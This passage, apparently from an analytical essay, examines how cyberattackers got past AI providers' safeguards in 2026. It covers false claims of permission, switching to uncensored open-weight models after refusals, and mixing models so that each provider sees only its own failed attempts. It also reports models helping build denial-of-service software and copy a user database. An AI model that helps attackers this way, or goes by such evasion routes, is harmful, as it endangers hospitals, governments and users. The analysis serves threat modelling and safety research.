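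Opus 4.8 also did well in FAR.AI's test of ready-made jailbreaks, where none of the 500 expert combinations was universal. That result is compatible with the attacks. The hackers needed help with many ordinary-looking steps, which were harmful because of whose network they targeted. They didn't need a single technique that would unlock most of a list of plainly harmful requests. A provider's model can therefore do very well in tests for universal jailbreaks while some customers still use it to break into hospitals.

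These groups would have gained little from testing jailbreaks privately, because a cover story that works on the first or second try doesn't require a long search. Losing an account may not have hurt them much either. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy service in China that could switch to other AI tools, so a ban might have delayed it only briefly.

Some of the attackers in Talos's logs did leave the kind of evidence that providers look for. One, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building software for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The model repeatedly objected and the attacker argued back, but the basic software was already finished by then, so if the provider was counting refusals, the count rose too late to prevent it. Talos reports no ban, though logs from the attacker's computer might not show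 one.

### Moving to an open-weight model

Attackers can also switch models when one refuses. A Spanish-speaking hacker in Talos's collection wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. After arguing at length with a model that kept refusing, the hacker switched to an uncensored one (never trained to refuse, or with that training removed), which complied. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, which held records on over 1,300 users. The first model's provider could have seen the failed requests but none of the attack that followed.

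The security company ReliaQuest reported in June 2026 that criminals more generally were switching from leading closed models to uncensored versions of Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. The Russian news article *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (roughly, "Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse") describes the findings (Antipov, 2026). According to ReliaQuest, the closed models' safeguards disrupt attacks partway through, and criminals can't reliably get around them. The uncensored models do worse work but behave predictably, and because they run locally, no provider can cut off a session.

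Bans evidently matter to some criminals, as the safety arguments assume, but ReliaQuest describes them responding by going elsewhere. A criminal who does all the work on a privately run model has no reason to test jailbreaks for a monitored service.

Alger (2026) reports that the security firm ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the download site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". They were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. The download count is a poor measure of crime, because many people want an uncensored model for fiction or legitimate security work, and one person or program can account for many downloads.

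The word "boycott" in Antipov's headline is an overstatement. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the hackers in Talos's logs used mostly closed models. However, Talos searched for logs from tools that people mainly use with closed models, which favours that result. Someone who chats with a local Qwen model, for example, leaves no Claude Code history. Talos's logs are therefore good evidence of how attackers persuade closed models but can't reliably show how many attackers use them.

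ReliaQuest and Talos also seem to disagree about how well safeguards work, perhaps partly because getting some help is different from getting it reliably. The denial-of-service attacker got working software and then a long series of refusals. Talos counts this as a failure of the safeguards, while ReliaQuest might count it as an attack disrupted partway through.

Several espionage cases involve DeepSeek models. The Chinese-linked group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations using DeepSeek and ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing networks, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The group extensively compromised the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker who used DeepSeek as the main reasoning model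 during the attack itself. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI, though other causes could have contributed.

These cases don't show attackers doing everything in private. DeepSeek publishes its models but also sells access to them over the internet, and it can log the prompts that attackers send through that service. Vapor Panda also used "another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), and Unit 42's attacker combined several AI platforms. In a campaign that Hunt.io researchers discovered in June 2026, the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro side by side to rework exploits and build phishing pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools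 for automated cyberattacks* (2026) lists government targets in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, along with financial firms on three continents.

| What attackers might do | Documented examples | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade the closed model directly | CrowdStrike's four groups, the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, many of the people in Talos's logs | Investigators find closed-model logs most easily |
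| Do everything on an open-weight model | ReliaQuest's general finding; Talos's Telegram hacker comes close, after first trying a model that refused | Few detailed cases, and often no proof that the model ran locally |
| Rehearse on an open-weight model, then use the closed one | None | Successful rehearsal would leave little to find |

Attackers in the detailed cases commonly keep several models at hand and use whichever is cheap, capable or likely to comply, a mixture that fits none of the three rows neatly. CrowdStrike's researchers noticed that the groups exploited differences between models' safeguards, even among models from one company. Using several models has some of the same effect as rehearsal, since each provider sees only the failed attempts on its own models.

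### Why rehearsal would be hard to see

The empty row in the table is limited evidence that attackers don't rehearse, because investigators can't expect to notice rehearsal. Providers report only the misuse they catch. An attacker who fails a hundred times on a local model and then succeeds on the first live query leaves the provider little that would prompt an investigation. If the provider later notices the harmful answers, it sees a working jailbreak and an account with a clean record, so it can't easily tell whether the attacker rehearsed, bought the jailbreak or got lucky.

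Servers that attackers left unsecured are better evidence on this point, because they expose attackers who never raised a provider's suspicions. An attacker who tested jailbreaks on the same server would probably have left transcripts of repeated failed drafts against a local model. Tests on a different computer wouldn't show up, however, and someone careful enough to hide failed prompts from Anthropic would probably also put a password on the server.

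A rough calculation shows how much this second problem matters. Let s be the share of hacking groups that rehearse, and r the chance that such a group leaves its files exposed, relative to other groups. The chance that n exposed groups include none that rehearse is

((1 − s) / (1 − s + rs))ⁿ.

Exposed files revealed CrowdStrike's four groups, Vapor Panda and the attackers found by Hunt.io and Unit 42. Bot Mutiny notes that exposed files also revealed a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Claude agents against South Korean banks. Suppose these are eight separate groups and a thorough search of all their files found no rehearsal. The table shows the largest share of hacking groups that could rehearse and still leave at least a 5% chance of that result.

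| How likely a rehearsing group is to leave its files exposed | Largest plausible share of groups that rehearse |
| --- | --- |
| As likely as other groups | 31% |
| A fifth as likely | 69% |
| A twentieth as likely | 90% |

Even in the first row, eight groups are too few to rule out that a quarter of all hackers rehearse. In the last row, they provide almost no evidence about how many do. The real evidence is even weaker, because investigators publish only part of what they find and may not have been looking for rehearsal.

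These cases give no reason to think that attackers commonly rehearse jailbreaks on open-weight models. They show that many attackers manage without rehearsal, so the starting assumption should be that it is fairly unlikely in a hacking case, where attackers can easily try a false claim of permission. This conclusion doesn't carry over to biological weapons, where providers' classifiers are much stricter and claiming to be an authorised tester does little to justify a request.

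Some rehearsal may also be unintentional. Several of the groups kept files on their servers that seemed to confirm they had permission. A group running both DeepSeek and Claude could easily use the same file with both, and if it improved the file on DeepSeek first, it would have rehearsed without meaning to. Bot Mutiny doesn't report the order in which the groups tried their models.

### Whether a local model is enough

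An attacker with a capable local model may not need a monitored one. If so, they have no reason to rehearse jailbreaks on the local model, and the move ReliaQuest describes makes sense.

The best recent evidence for this objection is SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, which agrees with the average gap of about three months mentioned earlier. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it, so a user who wants that kind of help doesn't need to look for an uncensored copy.

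Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking test, so the comparison on hacking is probably based mostly on GPT-5.5. Both closed models already had stronger successors by the summer of 2026, when FAR.AI was testing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra has come out since, so an open-weight model a few months behind GPT-5.5 is further behind Astra.

It is also hard to tell from a gap in months what an attacker can't do. One way to convert the gap into task length is to use METR's figure, which has the length of tasks that models can finish doubling every 4.3 months. At that rate, a model three months behind could finish tasks about 62% as long (2^(−3/4.3)). If the best closed model can finish a ten-hour job, the open-weight one can finish a job of about six hours. An attacker who can divide the work into one-hour steps might hardly notice the difference. But METR measured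 mostly software work, and progress in hacking may happen at a different rate.

The gap probably mattered little for the attacks that CrowdStrike described. The groups exploited known kinds of weakness with models that were already behind the frontier. A good open-weight model can create phishing pages, guess passwords and scan for unpatched servers, and the Telegram hacker's uncensored model found real flaws in working apps.

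The same groups are also evidence against the strong form of the objection. They had capable open-weight DeepSeek models and still used Claude, a monitored service, for most of the work. The Spanish-and-English-speaking group even paired DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude versions that were well behind Anthropic's best. The groups may have chosen Claude for reasons other than ability, since Claude Code is convenient, the proxy may have been cheap, and they had found that Claude would usually help them.

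The gap between open-weight models and the newest closed models should matter most in finding unknown flaws, because attackers are competing with defenders to find them first. If a software company checks its code with the newest closed model and fixes what it finds within three months, an attacker whose model is three months behind will mostly rediscover flaws that are already fixed. An attacker who gets a model such as GPT-6 Astra to help could find them before the fix. Many organisations never install the fixes, so this advantage matters mainly against those that do.

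Help with a biological weapon works differently, because the attacker isn't racing anyone. Once an open-weight model can answer a set of questions correctly, a better closed model adds nothing on those questions. Brown and colleagues found this on their multiple-choice test, where GPT-5 gave no uplift to someone who already had Qwen3-235B. It might not hold for months of laboratory troubleshooting, which the test doesn't measure. SaferAI's result suggests the closed models' lead in biology is small, but nobody has published a breakdown of which biological tasks it covers.

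GLM-5.2 is also a poor stand-in for testing jailbreaks, since it refused none of SaferAI's requests in these fields. For someone preparing for Astra or Fable, gpt-oss-120B, which Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used, would be a better choice. A leading open-weight model that refuses nothing therefore gives attackers more direct help and less reason to rehearse jailbreaks, and it is less useful for rehearsing them.

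Private rehearsal is therefore useful to a fairly narrow set of attackers. They need something that only the newest closed models can do, can't get it by simply lying about having permission, and would be set back by losing their access. A well-funded group looking for an unknown flaw in a well-defended network could fit this description. So could someone with a stolen account that is exempt from some safeguards, since a replacement would be hard to get. The groups that left their servers open this year mostly wanted help with easier tasks.
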